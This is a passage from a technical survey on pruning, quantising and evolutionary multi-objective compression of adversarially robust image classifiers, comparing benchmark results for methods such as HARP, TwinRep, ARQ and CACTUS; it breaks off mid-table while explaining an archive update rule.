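In *Learning Adversarially Robust Sparse Networks via Weight Reparameterization*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2023) encourage sparsity without adding a penalty. Their method, TwinRep, replaces each weight with a product of two trainable factors, $\theta = ab$, during adversarial training. A gradient step changes the product by an amount proportional to $a^2 + b^2$. If the factors are equal, a weight of 1 moves 100 times as far as a weight of 0.01 for the same gradient. Small weights tend to stay small, which makes them safer to delete. After training, multiplying the factors together gives an ordinary network. A variant does the same for channels.

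PwoA (pruning without adversarial examples) avoids most of the computation of adversarial training. It prunes a robust network with ADMM, then fine-tunes the pruned network by distillation, with the original network as the teacher.

### The benchmark of Piras and colleagues

The original papers used different networks, sparsities and attacks, and many overstated adversarial accuracy by relying on PGD. Piras and colleagues therefore re-ran the methods that had usable code and tested the pruned models with AutoAttack at 8/255. They count 11 such methods but report results for ten. They produced 168 models, each in a separate pruning run, across two datasets (CIFAR-10 and SVHN), two networks (ResNet-18 and VGG-16) and three sparsities.

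The table gives clean and AutoAttack accuracy for unstructured pruning of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. "ADMM" is Ye and colleagues' method. MAD deletes the weights that matter least under attack. Li20 and RobustBird look for a sparse network early in training and then train it, while RST searches for one among random weights and does not train them.

| Method | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
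|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 83.38 / 45.40 | 83.38 / 45.69 | 83.11 / 45.50 |
| PwoA | 83.29 / 45.35 | 82.58 / 41.25 | 76.33 / 28.95 |
| FlyingBird | 80.69 / 46.49 | 77.42 / 46.10 | 75.40 / 42.02 |
| ADMM | 80.54 / 43.68 | 79.33 / 42.56 | 71.17 / 37.21 |
| HYDRA | 76.74 / 43.34 | 76.16 / 42.45 | 72.21 / 38.80 |
| RobustBird | 78.16 / 43.35 | 79.27 / 44.60 | 69.36 / 37.08 |
| TwinRep | 76.37 / 42.93 | 73.19 / 41.47 | 64.97 / 36.10 |
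| Li20 | 77.39 / 41.31 | 73.54 / 39.29 | 59.42 / 31.37 |
| MAD | 73.67 / 41.10 | 70.70 / 38.96 | 58.90 / 29.26 |
| RST | 60.92 / 14.31 | 56.93 / 16.76 | 48.90 / 15.16 |

At 90% sparsity, HARP has the highest clean accuracy and FlyingBird has the highest adversarial accuracy. HARP matches or beats the other eight methods on both measures, but its leads over PwoA are only 0.09 and 0.05 points, which a repeat run could reverse. At 95%, HARP and FlyingBird are again the only methods that no other method matches or beats on both measures. At 99%, HARP matches or beats every other method on both.

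If the number of weights is treated as a third objective, all 30 networks in the table can be compared, and only four are undominated: HARP at 95% and 99% sparsity, and FlyingBird at 90% and 95%. HARP's 90%-sparse network is dominated by its 95%-sparse one, which has the same clean accuracy and slightly higher adversarial accuracy. Counting FLOPs instead of weights might change this result, because networks of equal sparsity can differ in FLOPs. Zhao and Wressnegger observe that HARP tends to keep more weights in the first layers, where each weight requires more FLOPs, and in the last.

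The methods also started from different dense networks, which complicates the ranking. HARP's had 81.30% clean and 49.48% adversarial accuracy, HYDRA's had 79.28% and 46.92%, and ADMM's had 79.06% and 44.42%. HARP was already 5.1 points ahead of ADMM in adversarial accuracy before pruning, and it was 8.3 points ahead at 99% sparsity. However, when Zhao and Wressnegger pruned the same dense ResNet-18 with all three methods, HARP still had the highest adversarial accuracy at 99% sparsity, with 45.58% under AutoAttack, compared with 40.89% for HYDRA and 37.64% for ADMM.

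Whether HARP loses adversarial accuracy also depends on the dense network it starts from. In HARP's own paper, the dense network had 45.30% adversarial accuracy, which the 99%-sparse network matched. In the benchmark, HARP gained 1.8 points of clean accuracy and lost 4.0 points of adversarial accuracy. PwoA started from the same dense network and lost 20.5 points of adversarial accuracy but only 5.0 points of clean accuracy, probably because its student learns the teacher's answers on clean images without learning how the teacher resists attack.

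The low scores for MAD and RST may be unfair. Piras and colleagues could not reproduce the published CIFAR-10 results of either method, falling short by about 5 points for MAD and about 15 for RST.

HARP's advantage does not carry over to every dataset. On SVHN with ResNet-18 at 99% sparsity, HARP reached 93.38% clean accuracy but only 34.42% adversarial accuracy, while FlyingBird reached 92.15% and 41.80%. Some of the SVHN results look unstable. FlyingBird's adversarial accuracy on ResNet-18 rises from 39.81% to 47.43% as sparsity increases from 90% to 95%, and a few methods failed to train at all. ImageNet is harder for all of these methods. Zhao and Wressnegger's ResNet-50 had 60.25% clean and 28.79% adversarial accuracy before pruning, and 34.62% and 11.24% after HARP pruned it to 99% sparsity.

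Structured pruning gives a different ranking. These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Method | 50% sparsity | 75% sparsity | 90% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwinRep | 79.90 / 45.58 | 79.37 / 45.21 | 78.41 / 44.30 |
| HARP | 77.38 / 42.73 | 80.06 / 42.09 | 77.88 / 41.59 |
| PwoA | 83.44 / 44.79 | 81.77 / 37.85 | 76.41 / 28.56 |
| ADMM | 79.27 / 42.68 | 78.81 / 40.79 | 70.53 / 37.30 |

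At 75% sparsity, no method dominates TwinRep, HARP or PwoA. At 90%, TwinRep dominates the other three, and it loses only 1.5 points of clean accuracy and 1.3 points of adversarial accuracy between 50% and 90%. TwinRep's structured network at 90% sparsity even beats its unstructured one, which has 76.37% clean and 42.93% adversarial accuracy. Unstructured pruning could in principle choose the same weights, so its lower accuracy is due to the search or the training, not to a limit on what unstructured networks can achieve.

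### How much to prune in each layer

Piras and colleagues attribute the success of HARP and FlyingBird to their use of different sparsities in different layers. A uniform sparsity does harm because layers can differ greatly in size. In VGG-16, the first layer has 1,728 weights and the largest convolutions have about 2.4 million each. Pruning every layer to 99.9% sparsity leaves about 2,400 weights in each of the largest layers but only one or two in the first, and everything the network learns about the image must pass through those. Zhao and Wressnegger found that an earlier method, BCS-P, left two weights in the first layer, and accuracy fell to 10%, the same as random guessing.

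Layer-wise adaptive magnitude pruning (LAMP) is one way to avoid removing an entire layer too early, and it takes little computation. It scores each weight by dividing its square by the sum of the squares of that weight and all larger ones in its layer, then deletes the weights with the lowest scores across the whole network. In a layer with weights 1 and 2, the scores are $1/(1+4) = 0.2$ and $4/4 = 1$. The largest weight in every layer always scores 1, so no layer disappears while others have many weights left.

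Piras and colleagues measured the effect of this simple change by deleting the smallest weights of a ResNet-18, first at a uniform rate and then with LAMP's allocation. LAMP raised adversarial accuracy from 39.69% to 42.19% at 90% sparsity, and from 30.04% to 36.98% at 99%. The 36.98% is higher than the results of five of the ten methods in the benchmark, all of which use more elaborate training or search procedures.

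Zhao and Wressnegger ran a more direct comparison by using LAMP's allocation in both ADMM and HYDRA. The figures are ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and its adversarial accuracy under ten steps of PGD.

| Method | Allocation | 99% sparsity | 99.9% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADMM | uniform | 71.42 / 42.31 | 26.39 / 20.62 |
| ADMM | LAMP | 80.64 / 48.28 | 57.16 / 34.05 |
| HYDRA | uniform | 75.53 / 45.84 | 34.55 / 26.33 |
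| HYDRA | LAMP | 80.16 / 50.07 | 57.07 / 35.91 |
| HARP | learned | 80.25 / 50.36 | 63.99 / 39.39 |

Changing the allocation from uniform to LAMP raises adversarial accuracy at 99% sparsity by 6.0 points for ADMM and 4.2 for HYDRA, and at 99.9% by 13.4 and 9.6 points respectively. Switching from ADMM to HYDRA, which also changes the rule for choosing weights, adds 3.5 points at 99% sparsity under uniform allocation and 1.8 under LAMP. HYDRA with LAMP almost matches HARP at 99% sparsity, so most of HARP's advantage there can be achieved without learning the allocation.

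The evidence is weaker at extreme sparsity and on ImageNet. Zhao and Wressnegger also ran HARP with only its quotas or only its scores. On the ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training, at 99% sparsity, quotas alone gave 46.64% adversarial accuracy and scores alone gave 43.69%. At 99.9%, scores alone did better, with 35.92% against 27.54%. HARP with scores alone is very similar to HYDRA, yet HYDRA's uniform version reached only 26.33% at that sparsity. Differences in training procedure can therefore matter as much as allocation when very few weights remain. On ImageNet, the allocations from LAMP and a similar rule lowered HYDRA's accuracy.

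How the kept parameters are divided among layers matters most when pruning removes whole channels. *Non-Uniform Adversarially Robust Pruning* (Zhao, Königl and Wressnegger) used reinforcement learning to choose the share to keep in each layer, with the sum of clean and adversarial accuracy on 5,000 held-out images as the reward. It then applied HYDRA and ADMM with these shares. The following results are for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the channels left, again under ten steps of PGD.

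| Method | Uniform allocation | Learned allocation |
|---|---|---|
| HYDRA | 10.00 / 10.00 | 59.83 / 38.70 |
| ADMM | 56.24 / 32.65 | 67.04 / 41.38 |

The learned shares made much less difference when removing single weights instead of whole channels, and in some settings clean accuracy fell. A layer with only a few channels left is a bottleneck for the whole network, whereas the same number of weights scattered across the layer can still use many channels.

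### What adversarial fine-tuning contributes

Most of these methods adversarially train the sparse network for a long time, and two studies suggest that this training matters more than which weights are pruned. In *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues (2024) compressed networks with simple methods and then fine-tuned them for three epochs. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they pruned the filters with the smallest total absolute weight from both an ordinarily trained network and an adversarially trained one. The table gives clean and adversarial accuracy.

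| Network before pruning | No fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.68 / 0.00 | 89.74 / 0.00 | 81.98 / 56.99 |
| Adversarial training | 74.95 / 35.31 | 89.31 / 3.26 | 83.18 / 57.13 |

Whether the original network was robust made almost no difference after adversarial fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning recovered clean accuracy but removed nearly all the adversarial accuracy that the robust network had kept after pruning.

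The figures of about 57% are higher than those of any dense ResNet-18 in the benchmark of Piras and colleagues, which suggests the attack in this experiment was weak. Thorsteinsson and colleagues used AutoAttack's two PGD variants in their larger experiments, and adversarial accuracy was much lower. A WideResNet reached 75.92% clean and 19.99% adversarial accuracy after full adversarial training on CIFAR-10. An ordinarily trained version, stored in 8 bits and fine-tuned for three epochs, reached 80.88% and 20.77%. The researchers estimate that full adversarial training took 118 minutes, fine-tuning the uncompressed network 14, and fine-tuning a compressed one 10.

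The comparison is with a weak baseline, so it is only limited evidence that fine-tuning could replace adversarial training with less computation. The full training lasted only 20 epochs, and 20% is less than half of what the best pruned networks in the benchmark achieve. On CIFAR-100, the baseline had 3.09% adversarial accuracy, and Thorsteinsson and colleagues acknowledge that its training was inadequate. Three epochs of fine-tuning can recover what a short training run achieves, but it is unclear whether they could recover the accuracy of a fully trained network.

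*Beyond Pruning Criteria* (Bai, Tabia and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) compared five ways to choose which channels to delete, including choosing at random. After fine-tuning, all five gave similar clean and adversarial accuracy on ResNet-50, VGG-16 and MobileViT, a small transformer-based network. But on Tiny-ImageNet, with 75% of a ResNet-34's FLOPs removed, deleting the smallest channels gave 61.02% clean and 13.30% adversarial accuracy, compared with 59.77% and 10.84% for random deletion.

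The composition of the fine-tuning data had a much larger effect. For a ResNet-56 with 64% of its FLOPs removed, making 20% of the fine-tuning images adversarial raised accuracy under PGD at 2/255 from 44.25% to 66.81% and lowered clean accuracy only from 94.31% to 93.96%. Results for higher adversarial shares are less trustworthy. Bai and colleagues report 23.00% clean accuracy and 46.49% accuracy under attack when all the fine-tuning images are adversarial. Accuracy under attack cannot exceed clean accuracy if both are measured on the same test images and the attacker may leave an image unchanged.

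Bai and colleagues also propose setting each layer's pruning rate by its sensitivity. Their method takes one layer at a time and changes its weights slightly in the direction that most increases the loss on attacked images. If the loss rises a lot, it prunes that layer less. With the same adversarial fine-tuning, this allocation raised accuracy under PGD at 8/255 by 0.6 to 1.9 points in three of four comparisons and by 10.3 points in the fourth. All of these networks have at most about 21% adversarial accuracy at 8/255. Bai and colleagues tested them only with PGD and a one-step attack, so AutoAttack would probably give lower figures.

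The finding that the pruning criterion hardly matters applies to moderate compression. Bai and colleagues report that fine-tuning recovers most of the lost accuracy up to about 50% compression, but that accuracy falls under every criterion beyond 60–70%. At the benchmark's 99% sparsity, eight of the ten methods fine-tune or train the sparse network on attacked images, and their adversarial accuracy still ranges from 29% to 46%.

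## Lower precision and certified robustness

A FLOPs count misses what quantisation saves, so papers on quantisation usually measure cost in bit operations (BitOPs). If a layer's weights have $b_w$ bits and its activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer) have $b_a$ bits, then

$$\mathrm{BitOPs} = b_w \times b_a \times \mathrm{MACs}.$$

The earlier example layer, with 37,748,736 MACs, needs about 38.7 billion BitOPs at 32 bits, 2.4 billion with 8-bit weights and activations, and 0.6 billion (1.6% of the 32-bit count) with 4-bit weights and activations. Two-bit weights with 8-bit activations also need 0.6 billion, as does the 8-bit layer with half as many input and output channels. A search that counts BitOPs can therefore trade width for precision in each layer.

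BitOPs are only a rough guide to speed. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *ARQ*, estimate that a 5-bit version of MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, needs 56% more BitOPs than a 4-bit version but takes only 30% longer to run on one accelerator.

### How rounding error grows

Rounding can cancel an attack or magnify it. Suppose a layer rounds its activations to whole numbers. If an attack moves a value from 2.3 to 2.4, both round to 2 and the attack has no effect. If it moves the value from 2.3 to 2.6, the rounded value goes from 2 to 3, so a change of 0.3 becomes a change of 1. Large changes are more common deep in the network because each layer can magnify the change it receives. Ten layers that each magnify a change by up to 1.5 times can together magnify it by up to 58 times.

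In *Defensive Quantization*, Lin, Gan and Han (2019) rounded the activations of a Wide ResNet that had ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and measured the effect under a one-step attack at 8/255.

| Activation bits | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 94.8% | 39.3% |
| 5 | 94.7% | 30.2% |
| 4 | 93.9% | 19.0% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 14.1% |
| 2 | 84.9% | 8.5% |

Reducing precision to 5 bits lowers clean accuracy by 0.1 points and adversarial accuracy by 9.1 points. To counter this, Lin and colleagues add a training penalty that keeps every layer's singular values near 1, so that no layer greatly amplifies a change in its input. With the penalty, a 4-bit network reached 95.8% clean accuracy and 49.8% adversarial accuracy, slightly above its full-precision counterpart's adversarial accuracy. The penalty does not replace adversarial training, because a network with the penalty and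 1-bit activations kept only 4% accuracy under PGD at the same budget. Combining both with PGD adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD from 44% to 50%.

Rounding the weights adds an error in every layer, and later layers can amplify it. Attacked images are especially vulnerable because the attack has already reduced the correct class's lead. If rounding changes each class score by at most $\eta$, it cannot change a prediction whose lead is more than $2\eta$, but it may change any other. Kiselev (2026) found in *Boundary-Aware Quantization* that 6-bit weights reduced a CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy by only 0.29 points but changed 5.3% of its predictions on test images and 24.5% on images near the decision boundary.

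Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *DP-Net*, quantised networks that had already gone through TRADES training. Their method gives each filter a few permitted weight values, four in the 2-bit case, and picks the values with the smallest total squared rounding error. Once the weights are in order, each value serves an unbroken run of them, so a program can find the exact optimum step by step. The best way to split the first $n$ weights into $k$ runs has error

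$$G_{n,k} = \min_{i} \big( G_{i,k-1} + h(i+1, n) \big),$$

where $h(i+1,n)$ is the error from replacing weights $i+1$ to $n$ with their average.

A small MNIST network started with 99.46% clean accuracy and 96.87% adversarial accuracy under PGD. Rounding its weights to 2 bits lowered clean accuracy by 0.36 points and adversarial accuracy by 5.86 points, which nearly tripled its adversarial error. Adding the rounding error to the training loss reduced these drops to 0.05 and 2.05 points. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 lost more clean accuracy (22.19 points) than adversarial accuracy (16.15 points). Relative to its starting accuracies of 92.15% and 40.29%, however, it lost about a quarter of its clean accuracy and two fifths of its adversarial accuracy.

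Milder rounding of a robust network may do almost no harm. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2024) reduced the weights and activations of an adversarially trained ResNet-20 from 32 bits to 4 without retraining. Clean accuracy fell from 77.06% to 76.16%, while accuracy under PGD at 8/255 rose from 46.43% to 47.84%. The rise may mean only that rounding makes the gradients less useful to PGD. When they instead trained the 4-bit network further on clean images, clean accuracy rose to 88.95% and adversarial accuracy fell to 0.10%, the same failure that follows ordinary fine-tuning after pruning. They conclude that earlier studies disagreed about quantisation because those studies added adversarial training at different stages or not at all.

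### ATMC: three kinds of compression in one constraint

The method in *Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness*, ATMC, combines pruning, quantisation and factorisation, which replaces a large weight matrix with a product of smaller ones. It writes each layer's weight matrix as

$$W = UV + C$$

and minimises the adversarial training loss under two limits. The matrices $U$, $V$ and $C$ of all layers together may contain at most $k$ non-zero numbers, and each matrix may use at most $2^b$ different non-zero values.

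If $U$ and $V$ are zero, the first limit is ordinary pruning of $C$. If $C$ is zero, the limit favours factorisation. For example, a 100×100 matrix that is the product of a 100×5 and a 5×100 matrix needs 1,000 numbers instead of 10,000. Training can mix the two in any proportion. The second limit is quantisation, with values learned during training. ATMC solves the problem with ADMM, using one copy of the weights that satisfies the first limit and another that satisfies the second.

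These results are for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 under a seven-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255. The shares are the number of non-zero weights divided by the original number of weights.

| Numbers kept | Bits | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 32 | 75.69% | 48.75% |
| 0.5% | 8 | 74.86% | 48.10% |
| 0.1% | 32 | 56.78% | 36.08% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 55.88% | 35.29% |

Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts storage by a factor of four and lowers clean and adversarial accuracy by less than a point each. Cutting storage by a factor of five through sparsity alone lowers clean accuracy by 18.9 points and adversarial accuracy by 12.7. The comparison somewhat favors the 8-bit network, because the size calculation omits the space needed to record the positions of the non-zero numbers. ATMC also measures storage rather than BitOPs, and each run returns one network for one choice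 of $k$ and $b$.

### Certified robustness and randomised smoothing

Accuracy measured under a particular attack is an upper bound on true adversarial accuracy, because a stronger attack may lower it. Certified accuracy is a lower bound. It is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which there is a proof, called a certificate, that no perturbation within a stated radius changes the network's answer.

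Randomised smoothing is the most scalable way to get certificates. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, runs the network on each copy, and returns the most common answer. A small change to the image barely shifts the cloud of noisy copies, so it cannot change the vote by much. If the network gives the winning answer on at least a share $p > 0.5$ of the copies, no change with an l2 length below

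$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. The noise level $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a share of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64 and a share of 0.99 gives 1.16. Because a program has to estimate $p$ by sampling, the guarantee holds with a stated confidence, usually 99.9%.

These l2 radii are not comparable with the usual l-infinity budgets. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing each by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an l2 norm of 1.74, so a radius must be at least that large to cover the whole budget.

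Smoothing also multiplies the computation needed for each prediction. If a device uses 100 noisy copies of each input, a network with 1.5% of the original's BitOPs needs 1.5 times as many BitOPs per prediction as a single pass through the original.

### ARQ: choosing a bit-width for each layer

ARQ searches for the bit-widths that give the largest average certified radius (ACR) within a BitOPs budget. Images that the smoothed network gets wrong count as a radius of zero. With seven possible bit-widths, a network of 20 layers has $7^{40}$, or about $6 \times 10^{33}$, ways to assign them to weights and activations. ARQ therefore uses a reinforcement-learning agent, and each attempt has five steps:

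1. The agent goes through the layers in order and picks a bit-width for each layer's weights and another for its activations. The first and last layers always have 8 bits.
2. If the result exceeds the budget, the program lowers the bit-widths one layer at a time, starting from the last.
3. The program rounds the network and fine-tunes it for one epoch on noisy images.
4. It estimates the ACR from 500 images with 500 noisy copies each, reusing results from certifying the original network to save time.
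5. The agent's reward is the new ACR minus the original network's.

Yang and colleagues ran the search for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 at several budgets to trace the trade-off between ACR and BitOPs at each noise level. ARQ had the highest ACR of the methods compared at every point. At a noise level of 1.00 and a tight budget equal to a 3-bit network's BitOPs, its ACR was 0.97% below the full-precision network's, compared with 3.43% for the best competing method. At a noise level of 0.50, ARQ networks with the same BitOPs as 4-bit and 5-bit networks had a higher ACR than the full-precision network. Each new budget needs another search, which took 2.8 hours for ResNet-20 and 72 hours for ResNet-50.

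On ImageNet, ARQ's version of ResNet-50 needed 1.5% of the original BitOPs.

| Noise level | Clean accuracy, 32 bits | Clean accuracy, ARQ | ACR, 32 bits | ACR, ARQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 69.4% | 70.8% | 0.488 | 0.472 |
| 0.50 | 62.4% | 61.2% | 0.743 | 0.724 |
| 1.00 | 45.4% | 46.0% | 0.914 | 0.916 |

The noise level affects clean accuracy far more than the bit-widths do. More noise allows larger certified radii but obscures more of the image, and raising the noise level from 0.25 to 1.00 lowers the full-precision network's clean accuracy by 24 points. The differences between ARQ and full precision are small for a test on 500 images, where 1.4 points is seven images. They were larger on MobileNetV2, where ARQ lowered clean accuracy from 67.0% to 62.0% and ACR from 0.457 to 0.385 at a noise level of 0.25.

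Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that ACR is a questionable objective. The radius grows very quickly as $p$ approaches 1, so a small increase in $p$ on easy images can raise ACR more than a large increase on hard images. For example, in a problem with two equally common classes, a classifier that always gives the same answer is right on half the images. With the usual 100,000 noisy samples, it gets the maximum radius of about $3.8\sigma$ on those images, for an ACR of $1.9\sigma$. A classifier that is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every image has an ACR of only $1.28\sigma$.

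This bias does not seem to explain ARQ's results. Yang and colleagues also report certified accuracy at eight radii for a ResNet-20 at the 3-bit budget. ARQ scores higher than HAQ, a search guided by accuracy on noisy images, at six radii, the same at one and lower at one. Its largest lead is 1.2 points, so the practical gain is modest.

A smoothed 8-bit ATMC network had an ACR between 0.031 and 0.159, compared with 0.432 to 0.555 for ARQ. ATMC trains on attacked images and never on heavy noise, so this certificate does not suit it, and the low figures are not evidence that an attacker could easily fool the network.

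### CACTUS: one network for several compression levels

*Compression Aware Certified Training* (Xu and Singh, 2025) uses certificates that need no noise and no extra computation when the network runs. Interval bound propagation, the simplest such method, replaces each pixel value with the range of values an attacker could give it, then computes the range of every later number in the network. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no attack within the budget can succeed.

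The ranges tend to be too wide. For example, if $x$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, then $x - x$ is always 0, but a calculation that treats the two terms as independent gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. SABR, a training method that Xu and Singh build on, reduces this problem by computing ranges only for a small box around an adversarial example. A slower, more precise program then checks the trained network.

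Their method, CACTUS, trains one set of weights $\theta$ to work at several compression levels:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{\psi \in \mathcal{S}} \Big[ \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{std}(\theta_\psi) + (1-\lambda)\, \mathcal{L}_{cert}(\theta_\psi) \Big].$$

The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the full network and a compressed copy, $\theta_\psi$ denotes the weights after compression $\psi$, and the two losses measure clean and certified performance. For pruning, CACTUS picks a random pruning ratio for each batch. Rounding has no useful gradient, so for quantization CACTUS trains against the worst change to the weights, with each weight moving by at most $\eta$. Rounding to steps of size $q$ moves a weight by at most $q/2$, so the worst case covers the rounded network if $q \le 2\eta$, although training finds the worst change only approximately.

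The table gives clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a seven-layer network. Pruning removes the smallest individual weights in each layer.

| Compression | SABR | CACTUS for pruning | CACTUS for rounding | CACTUS for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.38 / 35.13 | 51.97 / 34.76 | 51.27 / 32.65 | 50.11 / 31.87 |
| 70% of weights removed | 49.96 / 31.73 | 51.94 / 32.46 | 45.62 / 27.94 | 48.63 / 31.20 |
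| 8-bit | 42.18 / 1.12 | 38.16 / 21.64 | 49.38 / 28.81 | 42.62 / 27.51 |

Training for compression slightly lowers the uncompressed network's accuracy. After pruning, the CACTUS version trained for pruning has 2 points higher clean accuracy than SABR and 0.7 points higher certified accuracy, though the certified gain is smaller than the variation between runs. The version trained for both kinds of compression is slightly worse than SABR after pruning. CACTUS helps much more when pruning removes whole structures, which also reduces FLOPs. At 70% structured pruning, SABR falls to 46.20% clean and 22.38% certified accuracy, while CACTUS keeps 50.76% and 30.41%.

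The largest gains come from rounding, but SABR may be an unusually fragile baseline. It loses 7 points of clean accuracy and 23 points of certified accuracy when rounded to 16-bit floating point, whereas the ResNet-20 of Li and colleagues lost 0.1 points of clean accuracy at 8 bits. CACTUS took 416 minutes to train for pruning and 365 for rounding, compared with 296 for SABR. However, one CACTUS training run gives a network for each compression level, while ARQ needs a new search for each budget.

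The main drawback of these certificates is lower clean accuracy. The best certified network in the table has about 31 points less clean accuracy than HARP's 99%-sparse ResNet-18, which was tested with AutoAttack at the same 8/255 budget. The designs differ, but much of the gap comes from certified training, which guards against combinations of values that no real image could produce. The loss is smaller at a budget of 2/255, where SABR's uncompressed network has 79.21% clean and 62.83% certified accuracy, and a CACTUS network with 70% of its weights pruned has 79.30% and 64.74%.

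## Evolutionary search and the archive of compressed models

Most of the methods described so far return one network per run, so a designer who wants to see the whole trade-off has to run them many times. An evolutionary search instead improves a group of configurations, called the population, over many rounds, called generations. Different members of the population can do well on different objectives, so a single run can return dozens of compressed models with different balances of clean accuracy, adversarial accuracy and FLOPs. The search needs no gradients, which suits compression because the numbers of channels and bits are integers.

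### Encoding, crossover and mutation

An evolutionary search represents each configuration as a list of numbers, called genes. For example, if a network has four stages and each gene is the percentage of channels that one stage keeps, (100, 75, 50, 50) keeps all the channels in the first stage and half of those in each of the last two. A program builds the network from its genes, trains or fine-tunes it if necessary, and measures the objectives.

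Published methods use very different genes:

- Poyatos, Molina and colleagues (2023), in *Multiobjective Evolutionary Pruning of Deep Neural Networks with Transfer Learning*, present MO-EvoPruneDeepTL, which gives each of 2,048 neurons one gene, 1 to keep it and 0 to delete it.
- Wang, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary multi-objective model compression for deep neural networks*, present EMOMC. One gene sets the share of weights to remove from every layer, and one more gene per layer sets its bit-width, from 1 to 23.
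- Geraeinejad, Sinaei and colleagues, in *RoCo-NAS*, search for new designs instead of compressing a trained network. A design has three blocks of up to six convolutions each, and 16 binary genes per block record which convolutions feed which.
- Khan and Asilian Bidgoli (2026), in *A Hierarchical Importance-Guided Multi-objective Evolutionary Framework for Deep Neural Network Pruning*, begin with only two genes, a lower and an upper threshold, and delete every weight whose value lies between them.

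More genes give finer control but a much larger space to search. MO-EvoPruneDeepTL's 2,048 binary genes allow about $10^{616}$ configurations.

Crossover mixes two parent configurations, reusing combinations that already work. In the uniform version, a coin toss for each gene decides which parent the child copies, and a second child gets the opposite choices. Parents (100, 75, 50, 50) and (50, 50, 75, 25) might produce (100, 50, 75, 50) and (50, 75, 50, 25). Mutation then changes a few genes at random, for example turning the first child's third gene from 75 into 50, and can introduce values that neither parent has.

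Some encodings restrict these operations to keep the networks valid. In a ResNet, the blocks of one stage add their outputs together, so they need the same number of channels. *ResNet-GA* (Wang, Liao and Liu) therefore cuts the parents' gene lists only at the boundaries between stages, and each mutation changes a whole stage.

### NSGA-II step by step

The search also needs a rule for deciding which configurations survive. The usual choice is NSGA-II, the second version of the Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm, which Kalyanmoy Deb and colleagues published in 2002. With a population of $N$ models, it works as follows:

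1. Create $N$ random configurations and measure their objectives.
2. Choose parents by tournament. Draw two models at random and keep the one with the lower rank, or, if the ranks are equal, the one with the larger crowding distance.
3. Create $N$ children by crossover and mutation, and measure them.
4. Put parents and children together and sort all $2N$ models into ranks.
5. Fill the next population with rank 0, then rank 1, and so on. When a rank no longer fits, keep only its models with the largest crowding distances.
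6. Return to step 2 until the generations run out, then output the models of rank 0.

Some searches stop earlier. *FAQNAS* (2025), which searches for networks that run partly on quantum hardware, stops after eight generations, or sooner if rank 0 stays the same for two generations.

Ranks come from non-dominated sorting. Rank 0 contains the models that no other model dominates. The program sets these aside, and the models that are now undominated form rank 1. It repeats this until every model has a rank. Six invented models show the result:

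| Model | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | GFLOPs (billions of FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 82% | 48% | 0.28 |
| M2 | 83% | 44% | 0.28 |
| M3 | 80% | 47% | 0.30 |
| M4 | 76% | 42% | 0.10 |
| M5 | 79% | 45% | 0.16 |
| M6 | 83% | 48% | 0.27 |

M4, M5 and M6 have rank 0. Among them, a more accurate model always needs more FLOPs, so none dominates another, and M1, M2 and M3 don't dominate them either. With these three set aside, M1 and M2 have rank 1. M1 dominates M3, so M3 has rank 2. If the next population holds only five models, M3 is left out.

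Crowding distance measures how isolated a model is from others of the same rank. For each objective, the program lines the models up in order and takes the gap between the model's two neighbours, divided by the range of that objective within the rank. It then adds up the gaps:

$$D(m) = \sum_{k} \frac{f_k(\text{next}) - f_k(\text{previous})}{f_k^{\max} - f_k^{\min}}.$$

A model with the highest or lowest value on any objective gets an infinite distance, which protects the ends of the front.

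Suppose a rank contains M4, M6 and two new models, M7 (78% clean, 44% adversarial, 0.14 GFLOPs) and M8 (82%, 47%, 0.20), and only three places remain. M4 and M6 are the extremes and stay. The other two have

$$D(M7) = \frac{82-76}{7} + \frac{47-42}{6} + \frac{0.20-0.10}{0.17} \approx 2.28,$$

$$D(M8) = \frac{83-78}{7} + \frac{48-44}{6} + \frac{0.27-0.14}{0.17} \approx 2.15.$$

M8 drops out, although it is only one point below M6 on both clean and adversarial accuracy and needs 26% fewer FLOPs. Crowding distance favors models far from their neighbors, regardless of how well they trade accuracy for computation.

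Crowding distance matters more as the number of objectives grows. In their review *Multi-Objective Archiving*, Li, López-Ibáñez and Yao (2023) point out that the chance that neither of two models dominates the other rises exponentially with the number of objectives. With three objectives, most of the population can end up in rank 0, and survival then depends on how isolated a model is.

### The archive update rule

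The population of NSGA-II has a fixed size, so it can lose good models. Many searches therefore also keep a separate archive of the best models found so far. The archive may only store results, or it may also supply parents for new models. Whenever the search has measured a new candidate, it updates the archive:

1. If a model in the archive dominates the candidate, or has exactly the same values, reject the candidate and stop.
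2. Otherwise, remove every archived model that the candidate dominates.
3. Add the candidate.
4. If the archive now exceeds its maximum size, remove one model.

With no size limit, the six models above change the archive like this if they arrive in numerical order:

| Arrival | What happens | Archive afterwards |
|---|---|---|
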